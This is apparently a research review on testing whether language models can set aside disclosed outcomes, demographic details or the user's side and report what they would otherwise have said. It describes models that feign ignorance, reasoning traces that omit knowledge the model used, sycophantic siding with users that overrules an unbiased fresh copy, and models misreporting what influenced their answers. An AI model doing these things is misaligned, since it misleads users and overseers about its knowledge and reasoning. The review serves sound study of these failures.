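If a fresh copy of the model already knows from its training that an alligator has 76 teeth, disclosing the number can hardly shift its estimate, so the lack of a shift is not evidence for or against hindsight bias. Jhang's situations came from a dataset published in 2011, and Jhang lists exposure to it during training as a possible influence on the results.

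The safest items are invented or concern events after the model's *training cutoff*, the date its training data end. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and sorted them by date. Of these, 201 had been resolved before the earliest cutoff among their nine models, and 276 were resolved after the latest.

Newer questions may be harder, so Li and colleagues also gave two models with different cutoffs the same questions, all from the last quarter of 2024. The model with the later cutoff forecast them better, although the two did about equally well on questions that neither could have seen. This is a good control, but cutoff dates are approximate. Li and colleagues give the later cutoff as December 2024 in one place and January 2025 in another, so some of the questions may have been resolved after it. Leaving several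 months between the questions and each cutoff would be safer.

A tester can also ask a fresh copy of the model directly about the outcome. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) describes a query that names a firm and a date but not what happened, and allows the replies "up", "down" and "unknown". The combined probability of "up" and "down" measures how strongly the model acts as if it remembers the result. A high probability can reflect a false memory, so the tester should also check whether the direction the model favours is correct.

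### The outcome may be good evidence

A higher estimate after the outcome can be reasonable, as with Fischhoff and Beyth's urn, so step 4 asks for the model's present view. Suppose the model puts the probability of the longer queue at 60 percent in foresight, 97 percent when it may use the outcome, and 68 percent when it should set the outcome aside. Using the outcome raises the estimate by 37 points, and 8 of those points remain when the model is supposed to set it aside.

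The estimate in step 4 also shows whether the model updated on the disclosure. If it still gives the longer queue a 60 percent probability after being told that the queue got longer, it ignored or rejected that statement, and a small hindsight shift is weak evidence that it can report its earlier estimate.

The outcome can also be evidence about what the model would have forecast. A model that usually forecasts well, but can't tell what it would have said about the café, might sensibly guess that it leaned toward what happened. Disclosing each outcome equally often, regardless of the foresight estimates, makes the disclosed outcome uninformative about those estimates. A consistent shift toward it then makes the reports less accurate, even if the guess was sensible.

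### Answers vary between runs

Suppose single estimates for the café have a standard deviation of 10 points. With one call for each of the four estimates, the standard error of the mean shift is also 10 points, so a shift of 9.5 points could easily be due to chance. With 25 calls for each, the standard error falls to 2 points.

Setting the temperature to zero does not eliminate this variation in commercial models. Christian and Mazor used that setting with GPT-4.1, but its token probabilities still varied substantially, so they averaged 50 calls. Li and colleagues averaged three runs per question, and Jhang repeated the calls for 12 of the 90 situations. A test also needs many questions, however often each is repeated, because the shift may differ from one question to another.

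The foresight estimates should also be recent. *From Hindsight to Foresight* (2026), a study of medical diagnosis, reran 30 cases to check whether new estimates could be combined with older ones. The rank correlation between the old and new probabilities for the reference diagnosis was only 0.54, so the final analysis used only the new estimates. If a tester compares last month's foresight estimates with today's reconstructed ones, the difference may reflect a change in the service or the procedure.

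Missing answers can also distort the comparison. When one model was given one of Jhang's situations, the provider's safety filter blocked all six calls that disclosed a particular outcome, but none of the other ten. Leaving out only the blocked calls would drop one outcome and keep the other. Jhang analysed only complete situations, then repeated the analysis with each missing estimate set to 0 or 100, whichever counted more against the hypothesis. One result in the hindsight experiment, for a different model, did not hold in the repeated analysis.

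### The instruction has effects of its own

Step 3 is needed because asking the model to "set the outcome aside" also changes the prompt. In Jhang's experiment, removing this request raised the estimates by less than 1 point in one configuration of Gemini 3.8 Flash and by about 54 points in Qwen3-8B. Qwen probably interpreted the question without the request as being about the outcome it had been shown, rather than about its earlier view. Someone who had tested only the wording without the request might have reported a very large hindsight bias.

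Instructions that seem equivalent can be different tasks. Christian and Mazor told models to ignore a person's race and gender, or asked what they would have decided without knowing them. The first task is to decide without using the information, and the second is to predict one's own decision. Answers to the second were about twice as far as answers to the first from those the models gave without the information. A tester should try several wordings, and should also use the retrospective wording with no outcome disclosed, to measure the effect of the wording alone.

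Apart from the detail being tested, the text has to stay the same across versions. Christian and Mazor adapted an older set of scenarios in which other wording varied along with race and gender. For example, two versions of a story about a military recruit also differed in grammar and in how favourably they described her. Christian and Mazor rewrote the scenarios from templates so that only the intended details and the matching grammar changed. In a hindsight test, a word such as "surprisingly" in the disclosure could similarly confound the results.

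### The model may be acting ignorant

A model asked to answer as if it did not know something may pretend to be ignorant. It might say that it would have guessed 40 teeth for an alligator, when 95 of 100 fresh copies answer 76. This shifts its answer away from the disclosed one. Several configurations Jhang tested showed small negative shifts, though Jhang does not settle on a cause.

To detect a model that is only acting ignorant, a tester can include questions that fresh copies of the model almost always answer correctly. A model that estimates its own knowledge accurately should say it would have known those answers, while one that is acting will deny it. The model's written reasoning is a poor guide to whether it is acting, because Li and colleagues found forecasts that benefited from knowledge the model was not supposed to use even when the reasoning never mentioned it.

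### Stated probabilities and token probabilities

Researchers can measure a model's confidence by having it state a number, such as "60 percent", or by reading the probability it gives to the token "yes", and the two measures may disagree. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, compared them across five open models and four sets of questions, keeping each answer and its stated confidence fixed. When they changed the context in which they read the token probability, the gap between the two measures changed by about as much as its original size. Most of that change came from the instruction.

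Testers should never calculate a shift by comparing a stated foresight estimate with a reconstructed estimate read from token probabilities. Even two token probabilities are hard to compare if their prompts differ, as they must when one asks for a present estimate and the other for a past one. If stated estimates and token probabilities shift by similar amounts from their own baselines, the measurement method is less likely to explain the result.

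Token probabilities also have practical complications. Christian and Mazor had to add up the probabilities of variants such as "yes" and "Yes", and OpenAI's interface gave them only the 20 most likely tokens. When no variant of a reply was among these, they used the probability of the twentieth token, the highest value the missing reply could have had.

The measured size of a change also depends on the scale. Rises from 50 to 60 percent and from 89 to 99 percent are both 10 percentage points, but the first adds 0.41 to the log-odds and the second adds 2.50. A tester should choose the scale before seeing the results.

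### False outcomes and irrelevant numbers

Some tests disclose only true answers. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), for example, counts a shift toward the true value as hindsight bias. But a model might also move toward the truth because the longer prompt helped it remember the fact or reason better. If it moves just as far toward a false answer when shown one, better memory or reasoning can't explain the shift.

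The false answer has to be believable. A model that has learned that pianos have 88 keys may reject a claim that they have 132, and people stop showing hindsight bias when experimenters discredit the answer. Invented situations such as the café avoid this problem because neither outcome contradicts anything the model has learned.

For numerical questions, a tester also has to rule out *anchoring*, the tendency of estimates to move toward any number someone has just seen. In a separate experiment, Jhang gave models numbers that were 1.5 times too high or too low and said they came from either a random-number generator or a reliable source. The same comparison would work in a hindsight test. If a random number shifts the reconstructed estimate as much as a disclosed answer does, the shift is not specific to learning an outcome.

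### A second model as predictor

An accurate report doesn't by itself show that a model has special knowledge of itself, because anyone can guess that a chatbot would know the capital of France but not the number of keys on an obscure instrument. To test for such knowledge, the tester can give a second model the same question and the same disclosed outcome, and ask it to predict what the first model would have said without the outcome. The tester then compares the first model's report and the second model's prediction with the foresight estimates from fresh copies of the first model.

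Researchers have long asked people to make similar judgments about others. Bernstein and colleagues showed participants a picture, then blurred it and slowly made it clear again. They asked participants to say when Ernie, a puppet for the youngest children and an imaginary peer for everyone else, would recognise it. Participants of all ages tended to think Ernie would recognise the picture sooner than they themselves had when they didn't yet know what it was.

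If the second model predicts the first model's foresight estimates as well as the first model does, general knowledge is enough to explain the first model's reports. If the first model does better, it may have *privileged access*, meaning knowledge of its own states that an observer with the same evidence lacks. It could also do better because the second model is weaker, so the second model should be at least as capable and should see examples of the first model's past answers.

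### What each design can establish

| Design | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical design with fresh copies | How far a model's reports differ from its answers without the disclosure | Whether the model remembers an earlier state, since it never gave an earlier answer |
| The same, disclosing each outcome in turn | Whether reports follow the disclosed outcome, true or false | Whether a model that rejects a false outcome would also resist a true one |
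| Memory design, first answer visible | Whether the model can find and repeat its answer | Whether it could estimate its earlier knowledge without the text |
| Memory design, first answer removed | Whether the disclosed truth biases the model's attempt to reconstruct its answer | Anything about memory, since the answer is gone |
| Questions from after the training cutoff | How the model answers when it has never encountered the outcome | What it would have said about older events before training on them |
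| A second model as predictor | Whether an outsider with the same evidence predicts the answers equally well | Where an advantage comes from, if the models differ in ability |

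## Estimates made after the outcome is shown in the prompt

Jhang's experiment is the closest counterpart to Fischhoff's, in which he gave students the result of a war and asked them to ignore it. Fischhoff's students raised the probability of the results they had read by 9.2 points on average. In five of the six language model configurations, the average probability of an outcome was instead slightly lower after disclosure than in foresight.

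### Ninety everyday situations

Jhang took the situations and their outcomes from COPA, a public set of questions about causes and effects, and used 15 of the 105 situations in a pilot and the other 90 in the main experiment. In the analysis plan, published on October 22, 2026, before the main data collection, Jhang predicted a positive hindsight shift and set 5 percentage points as the smallest shift of practical interest.

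A configuration is a model with particular settings. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the open-weight gpt-oss-120b ran at medium reasoning effort. Gemini 3.8 Flash ran once at low and once at high effort, and Qwen3-8B ran without reasoning.

The table shows average results when the models gave a single estimate. The first two numeric columns are hindsight shifts in percentage points. The last is the probability, in percent, that the models assigned to the disclosed outcome when they answered the original question again and could use what they had learned.

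| Configuration | Shift when asked to set the outcome aside (95% interval) | Shift without that request | Probability when free to use the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −2.3 (−3.6 to −1.0) | +46.0 | 100.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −3.2 (−4.8 to −1.6) | +0.8 | 75.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | −1.9 (−4.0 to 0.0) | +9.0 | 93.8 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | −4.0 (−6.0 to −2.1) | −3.1 | 75.7 |
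| gpt-oss-120b | 0.0 (−2.8 to +2.8) | +49.6 | 92.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | −7.8 (−12.2 to −3.2) | +46.4 | 94.0 |

Jhang formally tested the prediction of a positive shift in four configurations: GPT-6.1 Sol, Sonnet and the two versions of Gemini. The results did not support the prediction in any of them. Jhang included Qwen3-8B only for description, and the pilot suggested that 90 situations would be too few to test gpt-oss-120b reliably.

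The plan did not include a test for a negative shift, so Jhang reports the negative averages as a descriptive finding. All four are smaller in size than the 5-point threshold, and the interval for Gemini at low effort just reaches zero. The safest conclusion is that these four configurations showed no sign of the human bias on these questions. It is less certain that they have the opposite bias.

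The comparison with people is also imprecise. In an earlier study, between 25 and 30 people rated the probability of each outcome without knowing what had happened. Nobody has asked people to reconstruct their estimates for the same situations after learning an outcome. They might not show much hindsight bias on these questions either, since a large Brazilian replication of Fischhoff's experiment found almost none.

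### What the models did when they could use the outcome

GPT-6.1 Sol gives the clearest evidence that a model can set an outcome aside. When it was allowed to use the outcome, it gave a probability of 100 percent every time, so it had clearly processed the outcome. When Jhang asked it to set the outcome aside, its average estimate was within 2.3 points of its foresight average.

The results for Sonnet and for Gemini at high effort are harder to interpret. Both gave an average probability of only about 75 percent to events that, according to the prompt, had happened. Perhaps they treated "how likely is it?" as a question about similar situations in general. Because they made limited use of the outcome even when nothing prevented it, their small shifts are weaker evidence of whether they can set an outcome aside.

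Removing the request to set the outcome aside had the largest effects in the experiment. It raised estimates by 3.9 points for Sonnet, 0.85 for Gemini at high effort, and about 50 each for GPT-6.1 Sol, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-8B. The second column adds these increases to the shifts in the first column, showing how far each model's estimates without the request were from its foresight estimates.

The 46-point shift is several times larger than the average in any of Fischhoff's experiments, but it is probably not hindsight bias. GPT-6.1 Sol came close to its foresight estimates when the prompt included the request, so, like Qwen3-8B, it probably interpreted the shorter question as being about its present view. The distinction makes little difference to chatbot users, because anyone who asks "How likely would you have thought this was?" may get the model's present view worded as if it were an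 earlier one.

### The shift depends on the answer format

In Jhang's second answer format, the model gave five estimates with a weight for each, and the weighted average was used as its answer. Jhang compared these reconstructed estimates with foresight estimates in the same format.

The negative shift shrank to −1.4 in Sonnet, −2.0 in Qwen3-8B and −0.3 in Gemini at low effort. In Gemini at high effort, it became slightly positive, at +0.5. Only in GPT-6.1 Sol did it change little, at −2.7. Planned tests compared the formats for GPT-6.1 Sol, Sonnet and Gemini at both effort levels, and confirmed a difference for Sonnet and for Gemini at high effort.

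The most surprising result came from gpt-oss-120b, whose average shift was zero when it gave one estimate and +6.2 when it gave five, with a 95 percent interval from 3.6 to 8.8. The shift with five estimates matches the human pattern, at about two thirds of the size that Fischhoff found. This result was not among the planned tests for this model, so it needs a replication. Still, a tester who used only one format would have reached a conclusion about gpt-oss-120b's hindsight bias on these questions that depended on which format they chose.

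### Explanations for a negative shift

Jhang lists three possible influences on the negative averages without choosing between them: earlier exposure to the public questions, the wording of the reconstruction question, and noise in the foresight estimates. Exposure and noise seem unlikely to be enough to make the averages negative. A model that had learned the questions in training would probably answer them similarly before and after disclosure, which would bring the shift closer to zero but not below it. Chance errors should mostly cancel in the overall average, because it includes every outcome. Noise can bias the results when a tester sorts outcomes by their foresight estimates, since an estimate that was high by chance will usually be followed by a lower one.

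That leaves the wording, along with two explanations that involve the outcome itself.

The first of these is *overcorrection*. A model may recognise that the outcome has raised its estimate, try to subtract that influence, and subtract too much. Suppose that before seeing the outcome, it gives a 60 percent probability that the café's queue will get longer. It then learns that the queue did get longer, and its estimate rises to 97 percent. When asked to set the outcome aside, it adjusts down from 97 percent and ends at 57 percent.

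Some of the results fit this explanation. Sonnet's shift was close to zero without the request to set the outcome aside and −3.2 with it, as expected if the request caused the correction. Gemini's shift was also more negative at high effort than at low effort, and a model that reasons for longer has more opportunity to correct itself, but the two intervals overlap. At high effort, Gemini's shift was already −3.1 without the request, so overcorrection in response to the request can't explain most of it. Gemini might still have corrected itself because the question was about its earlier view.

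The other explanation is that the model is only imitating the answer of someone who hasn't seen the outcome. It can do this without estimating how much the outcome influenced it, which a model that overcorrects has to do.

The wording of the question could also lower the estimates, even if the outcome has no effect on them. A model might give more cautious estimates when asked what it would have said than when asked what it thinks.

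Jhang's four conditions cannot separate these explanations, because every question about the model's earlier view came after a disclosure and concerned the disclosed outcome. Two additional comparisons would help: the retrospective wording with nothing disclosed, and the disclosure of outcomes that the model already considered almost certain. With invented numbers, in percent, the explanations predict roughly the following:

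| Explanation | Retrospective wording, nothing disclosed (foresight estimate 60) | Near-certain outcome disclosed (foresight estimate 98) |
|---|---|---|
| The wording lowers all estimates | 57 | 95 |
| Overcorrection | 60 | 98 |
| Acting ignorant | 60 | Well below 98 |

The second comparison distinguishes overcorrection from acting. If the outcome raised a model's estimate only from 98 to 100, a model correcting for that influence would have almost nothing to correct, whereas a model playing someone who doesn't know the outcome would still lower its estimate. The prediction for overcorrection assumes that the size of the correction depends on how much the outcome changed the model's estimate. In the second comparison, but not the first, a model that always subtracted a fixed amount would look more like one affected by the wording.

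Disclosing one outcome and asking about the other would also help, because a model that lowers both estimates may be giving lower numbers after any disclosure. Several causes could operate at once, and they may differ between models. For instance, the change in gpt-oss-120b between formats could come from a pull toward the outcome and a correction that balanced each other in one format but not in the other.

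### Why a shift near zero is not evidence of recall

With one estimate per question, gpt-oss-120b had an average shift of 0.03 points. This does not show that the model remembered its earlier view, because in the hypothetical design it has none to remember. It could instead use the description of the café to estimate the chance of a longer queue from scratch. If it ignored the outcome, it would arrive at about the same number as in foresight, because the same weights were processing nearly the same text. Similarly, a person who had lost their diary could work out what they must have thought by going through the old evidence again, but even a correct answer would not be a memory.

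Individual answers can also be wrong when the average shift is zero. The width of the interval for gpt-oss-120b implies that the shifts for single situations had a standard deviation of about 13 points. Some of that spread comes from ordinary variation between runs, since Jhang used one call for most estimates. But even if half of it does, the model's reconstructed estimate for any one situation could easily be off by 5 or 10 points.

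When gpt-oss-120b was allowed to use the disclosed outcome, it gave that outcome an average probability of 93 percent, so at least this model did not simply ignore the disclosure.

For many purposes, a good re-estimate is enough. Someone who wants to know how predictable an event was can use either an estimate the model remembers or a new one. The difference matters for questions about a particular occasion, such as why a model recommended a drug last Tuesday. A new estimate describes what the model would typically say, which may differ from what it said that day.

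### Studies that found a shift toward the outcome

In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg and colleagues tested 20 language models for 30 human cognitive biases, including hindsight bias, and found each one in at least some of the models. They generated 30,000 tests set in various decision-making situations. According to *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), they ranked 188 known biases by how often researchers cited them and kept the top 30 that they could meaningfully test on a language model.

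That result is compatible with a strong hindsight bias in most models or a weak one in a few. The test discloses only true values, so some of the movement could also reflect better memory or reasoning. Jhang avoided this problem by disclosing both outcomes in turn. Malberg and colleagues also tested models available in 2024, while Jhang's set includes some released about two years later. The studies therefore don't contradict each other, but Jhang's is the better guide to whether current models can disregard a disclosed outcome.

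The other study, *Hindsight Bias in Clinical Temporal Reasoning* (Matsuura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), examined how language models judge a patient's timeline when they also see data from later in the case. According to Jhang, the models' judgments shifted depending on the outcome, in a way consistent with hindsight bias.

Medical timelines offer much more to reinterpret than the brief everyday situations in Jhang's questions, which may explain why the timelines produced the bias and the questions did not. Fischhoff's students changed their minds about which facts were relevant once they knew who had won the war. Similarly, a later diagnosis can make many facts in a patient's history more or less important, and a request to ignore the diagnosis might not undo all of those changes. Running Jhang's four conditions on longer cases would test this explanation.

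Medical records also make it hard to get an estimate free of hindsight, because doctors often write case descriptions after they know the diagnosis. Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, measured the effect by giving four open models different descriptions of the same emergency patients and asking for a diagnosis. The models were right in 25.4 percent of cases when the description used only information from around the time of arrival. Accuracy rose to 39.7 percent with summaries of the kind used in tests of medical AI, and to 45.3 percent with the history in the hospital's discharge notes.

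Deleting the names of diagnoses from all the descriptions hardly changed these gaps. The later texts still contained revealing details, such as "melena", a term for black stools caused by bleeding in the gut. The database does not include the notes that emergency doctors wrote when the patient arrived, so some of those details may already have been known then. Zhu and colleagues therefore treat the gaps as an upper limit on the effect of hindsight. In a test of hindsight bias, a description with such details would raise the foresight estimate for the correct diagnosis before the tester disclosed anything, making the measured hindsight shift too small.

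*From Hindsight to Foresight* is relevant to a different kind of report, in which a model says what information it would have looked for. On 181 medical cases, the model DeepSeek V3.2 had to request facts one at a time. Separately, it saw all the facts in each case, but not the official diagnosis, and ranked the facts that were most useful for diagnosing the case. It diagnosed 33.1 percent of cases correctly after making three requests, and 73.5 percent when given the three facts it had ranked highest.

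In 64.6 percent of cases, the model's first six requests did not turn up the fact that it ranked highest once it had seen everything. If a doctor showed it the completed case and asked what it would have checked first, naming that fact would usually be wrong. The experiment did not ask the model what it would have requested, so it did not test for hindsight bias.

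## Deciding as if one did not know, and asking a fresh copy instead

Earlier in 2026, before Jhang's study, Christian and Mazor had used the same hypothetical design, but they asked models to set aside a person's race and gender instead of a disclosed outcome. Suppose a model decides whether a student should get a scholarship, and the application says that she is a Black woman. To keep her race and gender from affecting the decision, the model has to work out what it would have decided without them. A fresh copy that reads the application without those details shows what the model would have decided, which Christian and Mazor call the blinded response.

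### Scholarships and kidney transplants

Christian and Mazor tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 65 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to award a scholarship or give a patient priority for a kidney transplant. "Yes" was always the better outcome for the person. Each decision came in eight versions, one for each combination of two genders and four races, for a total of 520 prompts. A ninth version of each decision left out gender and race and called the person "they". Christian and Mazor measured the log-odds of "yes" against "no".

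When the prompt asked only for a yes or no, Qwen's answers differed from its blinded responses by an average of 1.34 log-odds units, and GPT-4.1's by 3.85. When the prompt asked what the model would have decided if it hadn't known the person's race or gender, the differences rose to 5.46 and 9.24. Instructing the models to ignore race and gender led to smaller differences than asking that question, but larger ones than giving no instruction.

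An error of 5.46 units multiplies or divides the odds by about 235, but it doesn't always change the decision. For example, a fall from 12 units to 6 only lowers the probability of "yes" from 99.999 to 99.8 percent. The averages show how badly the models reproduced their blinded responses, but they don't show how many people would have received a different decision.

An invented example shows how such instructions could still reduce the average differences between groups. Suppose the blinded log-odds of a scholarship are 3.

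| Prompt | Log-odds for a white student | Log-odds for a Black student | Gap between groups | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 3.5 | 4.5 | 1 | 1 |
| "If you didn't know" | −2 | −2 | 0 | 5 |

With the instruction, the model treats the two students equally and turns both down, although its blind copy would have accepted them. Someone who compared only the group averages would conclude that the instruction had worked.

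A newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna, made a similar mistake in an experiment reported in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (Arnold, Calvo and colleagues, 2026). Another participant drew a coloured chip and reported its colour, and the model had to rate the report's reliability. The reports were true 80 percent of the time, though the model didn't know this. A rating of 0.5 meant the report was worthless. At low reasoning effort, Luna gave this rating to 34 percent of participants described as Black and 13 percent of those described as white. After an instruction to treat the description as irrelevant, it gave the rating to between 63 and 93 percent of every group, including participants with no description. If the instruction had only removed the influence of the description, the ratings for that last group would not have changed.

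### Editing the text inside the conversation

A model might find the task easier if it could see the application without the unwanted details. In another condition, Christian and Mazor asked the model to rewrite the text without race or gender, then inserted a correct version as the model's reply so that poor editing couldn't affect the result. They then asked the model to imagine that it had never seen the original and to decide from the edited version alone.

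They found that this kind of rewriting can help, but the reply of an actual blind copy brought the answers closer to the blinded responses. With rewriting, the original text was still in the context, so the model could draw on it.

### Disputes with the user on one side

In the second set of materials, the detail to ignore was which side the user was on. Christian and Mazor wrote 60 disputes, each with two accounts of the same facts. In one, a roommate who washes up right after dinner argues with one who leaves the dishes to soak overnight. Every prompt contained both accounts and asked whether the model sided "with me or with them". Only the order of the accounts and which one was labeled "my side" or "their side" varied, giving 240 prompts.

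Moving the user from one side to the other changed the log-odds for that side by an average of 16.1 units in Qwen and 9.3 in GPT-4.1. A model that judged by content alone would support the tidy roommate equally whether or not that roommate was the user.

Instructions barely reduced Qwen's bias, which stayed above 11 units with all of them. GPT-4.1 still had a bias of between 2.5 and 6.6 units when told to ignore the user's identity or to answer as if it didn't know which party was the user. Telling it "Do not be sycophantic" reversed the bias to −5.9, in favour of the other party.

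More recent models also overcorrect when they have to keep something out of their writing. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave models a secret word and asked for a story. A guesser then had to pick which of two stories was written with a given word. When Claude Opus 4.6 was told not to mention or hint at the word, the guesser was right 78 percent of the time. When it was told to avoid every theme connected with the word, the guesser was right only 25 percent of the time, far below the 50 percent expected by chance. With "patience" as the secret, Opus wrote about a man who hurls a plate at the wall and speeds off in his car. A writer who had never seen the word would have had no reason to favor or avoid its themes.

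### Self-calling

If given the means, a language model can consult a fresh copy of itself before it decides. Christian and Mazor call this *self-calling*.

1. The model receives the decision, along with a tool that sends a prompt to a fresh copy of the same model.
2. It writes a prompt for the copy that leaves out the biasing details.
3. The copy answers, and its answer goes into the original conversation.
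4. The model gives its own decision, and may follow the copy or overrule it.

The models did not use the tool reliably. On the decisions about race and gender, Qwen called it often, while GPT-4.1 almost never did unless the prompt contained an instruction about bias. On the disputes, Qwen hardly ever called a copy, but GPT-4.1 did so in roughly 20 to 70 percent of its responses, most often when the prompt included nothing about sycophancy.

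Writing a good prompt for the copy is also harder than it looks. A model that deletes "woman" but leaves "she" still reveals the person's gender, so Christian and Mazor checked the calls for pronouns as well as explicit mentions of gender. In the disputes, the models often told the copy too little for it to judge. Christian and Mazor therefore supplied correctly edited prompts to find out what models do with a proper blind answer. For the disputes, they replaced "my side" and "their side" with labels such as "Person D's side" and "Person Q's side".

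They then measured the model's decision after each possible reply and weighted the two by how likely the copy was to give them:

P(yes) = *b* × P(yes after the copy says yes) + (1 − *b*) × P(yes after the copy says no)

Here *b* is the probability that the copy says yes. If *b* is 0.9, and the model says yes 95 percent of the time after a yes and 10 percent of the time after a no, its overall probability of saying yes is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.865, which is close to the copy's 0.9.

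On the decisions about race and gender, both models nearly always followed the copy. Their average error was lower than with no instruction, and they no longer showed a significant bias for or against any group. On the disputes, Qwen followed the copy in 85 percent of cases and GPT-4.1 in 79 percent. A significant bias toward the user remained, but it was much smaller than with instructions alone.

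The copy replied with a single word, which doesn't show how often it would give the same answer. If it would answer yes in 55 out of 100 tries, a model that relies on one reply will treat a near tie as settled. Calling the copy several times and passing on the share of yes answers would fix this, but it would take more compute.

### Did the models know they were favouring the user?

Both models followed the copy more often when its reply favoured the user. GPT-4.1 followed 83 percent of favourable replies and 76 percent of unfavourable ones, and Qwen followed 94 and 89 percent. (Qwen's overall figure of 85 percent is lower than both, so it must cover a different set of cases.) Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes *knowingly* sycophantic, because the models had an unbiased answer from their own copy and overruled it more often when it went against the user.

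GPT-4.1 could produce these numbers without any knowledge of bias, though. Suppose it just adds up two influences. The copy's reply moves its log-odds by 1.37 toward the side the copy chose, and the words "my side" always add 0.22 in favour of the user. It would then follow a reply that favours the user 83 percent of the time (log-odds of 1.59) and one that doesn't 76 percent of the time (log-odds of 1.15), which are the observed rates.

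Models weigh advice unevenly even when there is no one to flatter. According to *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), Gemma 3 12B and GPT-4o were more likely to keep their first choice when they could see it, yet they gave opposing advice more weight than an ideal reasoner would. In Christian and Mazor's test, the models hadn't stated a choice before the copy replied, so the first effect may not apply.

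If models side with users to please them, they should do so less when the user can't see the answer. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested this on GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna and Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. They took multiple-choice questions that a model answered correctly and added a user's claim that a wrong option was right. The prompt said either that the user would see the answer or that only an independent grader would. The false claim shifted the answers by similar amounts in both cases, although the models understood who would read them. Shapira and colleagues conclude that models mostly treat the user's claim as evidence and give it too much weight.

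This weakens the case that the bias is knowing, but doesn't settle it. A user's claim about a fact could be evidence, whereas the label "my side" in a dispute is not evidence of who is right. The audience might matter more in disputes.

The same experiments don't show why the models deferred to the copy at all. Shapira and colleagues found that false answers from a lookup tool were among the most persuasive false claims. Christian and Mazor's copy also replied through a tool, so the models may have been trusting tools in general rather than recognising the reply as their own unbiased view. Having the same tool return another model's answer or a random one would distinguish these explanations, as would repeating the disputes with a grader as the only reader. Until someone runs such controls, the selective overruling is good evidence that the models were still biased toward the user, but poor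 evidence that they knew about the bias.

Self-calling still shows when a model overrules its copy, whatever the cause. Anyone can read the prompt sent to the copy and the copy's reply, and see whether the model followed that reply.

### People who played with the solution in view

Christian and Mazor write that language models, "just like humans", cannot simulate their blinded selves, but the human evidence is more favourable than that. In *Pretending Not to Know Reveals a Capacity for Model-Based Self-Simulation*, Mazor et al. (2026) asked 1,001 people to play a game. Half played Battleship, searching for three hidden ships on a five-by-five grid, and half played Hangman. Each person played five normal games and five in which the solution stayed on the screen and they had to pretend not to know it. In those games, players earned a bonus if their choices and timing looked like those of people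 who didn't have the solution.

Players were surprisingly good at pretending not to know the answer. In Battleship, they needed about 16 clicks to find all the ships whether they were pretending or not. In Hangman, pretenders made 2.8 wrong guesses per game, compared with 1.9 in normal games, but the words that led to more wrong guesses in normal games also did so in pretend games (rank correlation 0.97). Pretenders made wrong guesses that were sensible given what they were supposed to know, and they slowed down after a hit, as players in normal games do.

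Other players who watched replays could not tell the two kinds of game apart, judging correctly 51 percent of the time. A simple statistical classifier reached 72 percent in Battleship, where it had to choose between two games, and 60 percent in Hangman. It could tell them apart because the pretenders slightly exaggerated normal play. Real Battleship players made successful guesses 109 milliseconds faster than unsuccessful ones, while pretenders made them 293 milliseconds faster. The number of misses also varied less across pretend games, with a standard deviation of 1.6 instead of 2.6, as if each player were acting out a typical game.

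Mazor et al. take this as a sign that people run a simplified model of their own thinking. If players had merely tried to suppress the solution and partly failed, their games should have been noisier than normal ones, but they were more uniform. Suppression may still have played a part, but only a few players mentioned it afterwards, and excluding them didn't change the main results.

The clearest failure came when players had to finish a half-played game of Hangman in which the word was a fruit, shown as _A_A_A. Among people who didn't know the word, 90 percent guessed B or N next, evidently thinking of BANANA. Among pretenders, 78 percent of those who knew the word was BANANA guessed B or N, but only 29 percent of those who knew it was PAPAYA did. Many in the PAPAYA group avoided P, so they understood that papaya would be hard to guess, but they didn't realise that banana would have come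 to mind at once.

Judging between visible options seems easier to imitate than coming up with an idea. A chatbot that has just read the answer to a question has to do the latter to say what it would have answered otherwise, because the wrong answer it would have given does not appear in the conversation.

These results aren't directly comparable with those for the models. The players made a series of choices for a reward, and many of the comparisons use averages over hundreds of people. Qwen and GPT-4.1, by contrast, each gave a one-word answer that Christian and Mazor checked case by case. The correlation of 0.97 does not mean that any one player knew how many guesses a particular word would have taken.

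### Newer models

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and GPT-4.1 are old models, and neither could reason before answering in these tests. Christian and Mazor argue that progress won't remove the problem, because a more capable model also has a more capable self to simulate. Jhang's results count against a strong version of this argument, because GPT-6.1 Sol stayed close to its foresight estimates, at least on average, without having to simulate itself in detail.

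*I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim, 2026) also compares models' reports of what they would have answered with their answers in reruns. Ten models that can read images, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, received a film's plot summary and its poster. They named the film's genres and reported which genres they would have named from the summary alone and from the poster alone. According to these reports, neither input alone would have led to the same answer for 14 percent of films. When the models were rerun with each input alone, this was true for 38 percent. The models thus overestimated how often one input would have been enough to reach the same answer, which resembles hindsight bias, although they were not shown a correct answer. The main runs had reasoning switched off, but two models that reasoned before answering showed the same pattern.

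Models also misjudge whether a user's suggestion changed their answer. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) counted a suggestion as influential if the model gave the suggested answer when the suggestion was present, but at most once in four reruns without it. The model had to end its reply by naming what its answer relied on. Eleven leading models scored between 0.50 and 0.66, where guessing would score 0.50. Nine of them named fewer than a third of the influential suggestions. GPT-5.5 named 55 percent, but it also named 23 percent of the suggestions that had made no difference.

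Zhou and colleagues then corrected the last line of each reply to match the reruns and trained four open models on the corrected replies, which raised the models' scores to between 0.85 and 0.90. The models can therefore learn to predict what a fresh copy would do. They could do this without looking inward, by learning which kinds of question they tend to follow suggestions on, and Zhou and colleagues don't claim that the models look inward. Training on user suggestions alone made the reports less accurate for other sources, such as search results.

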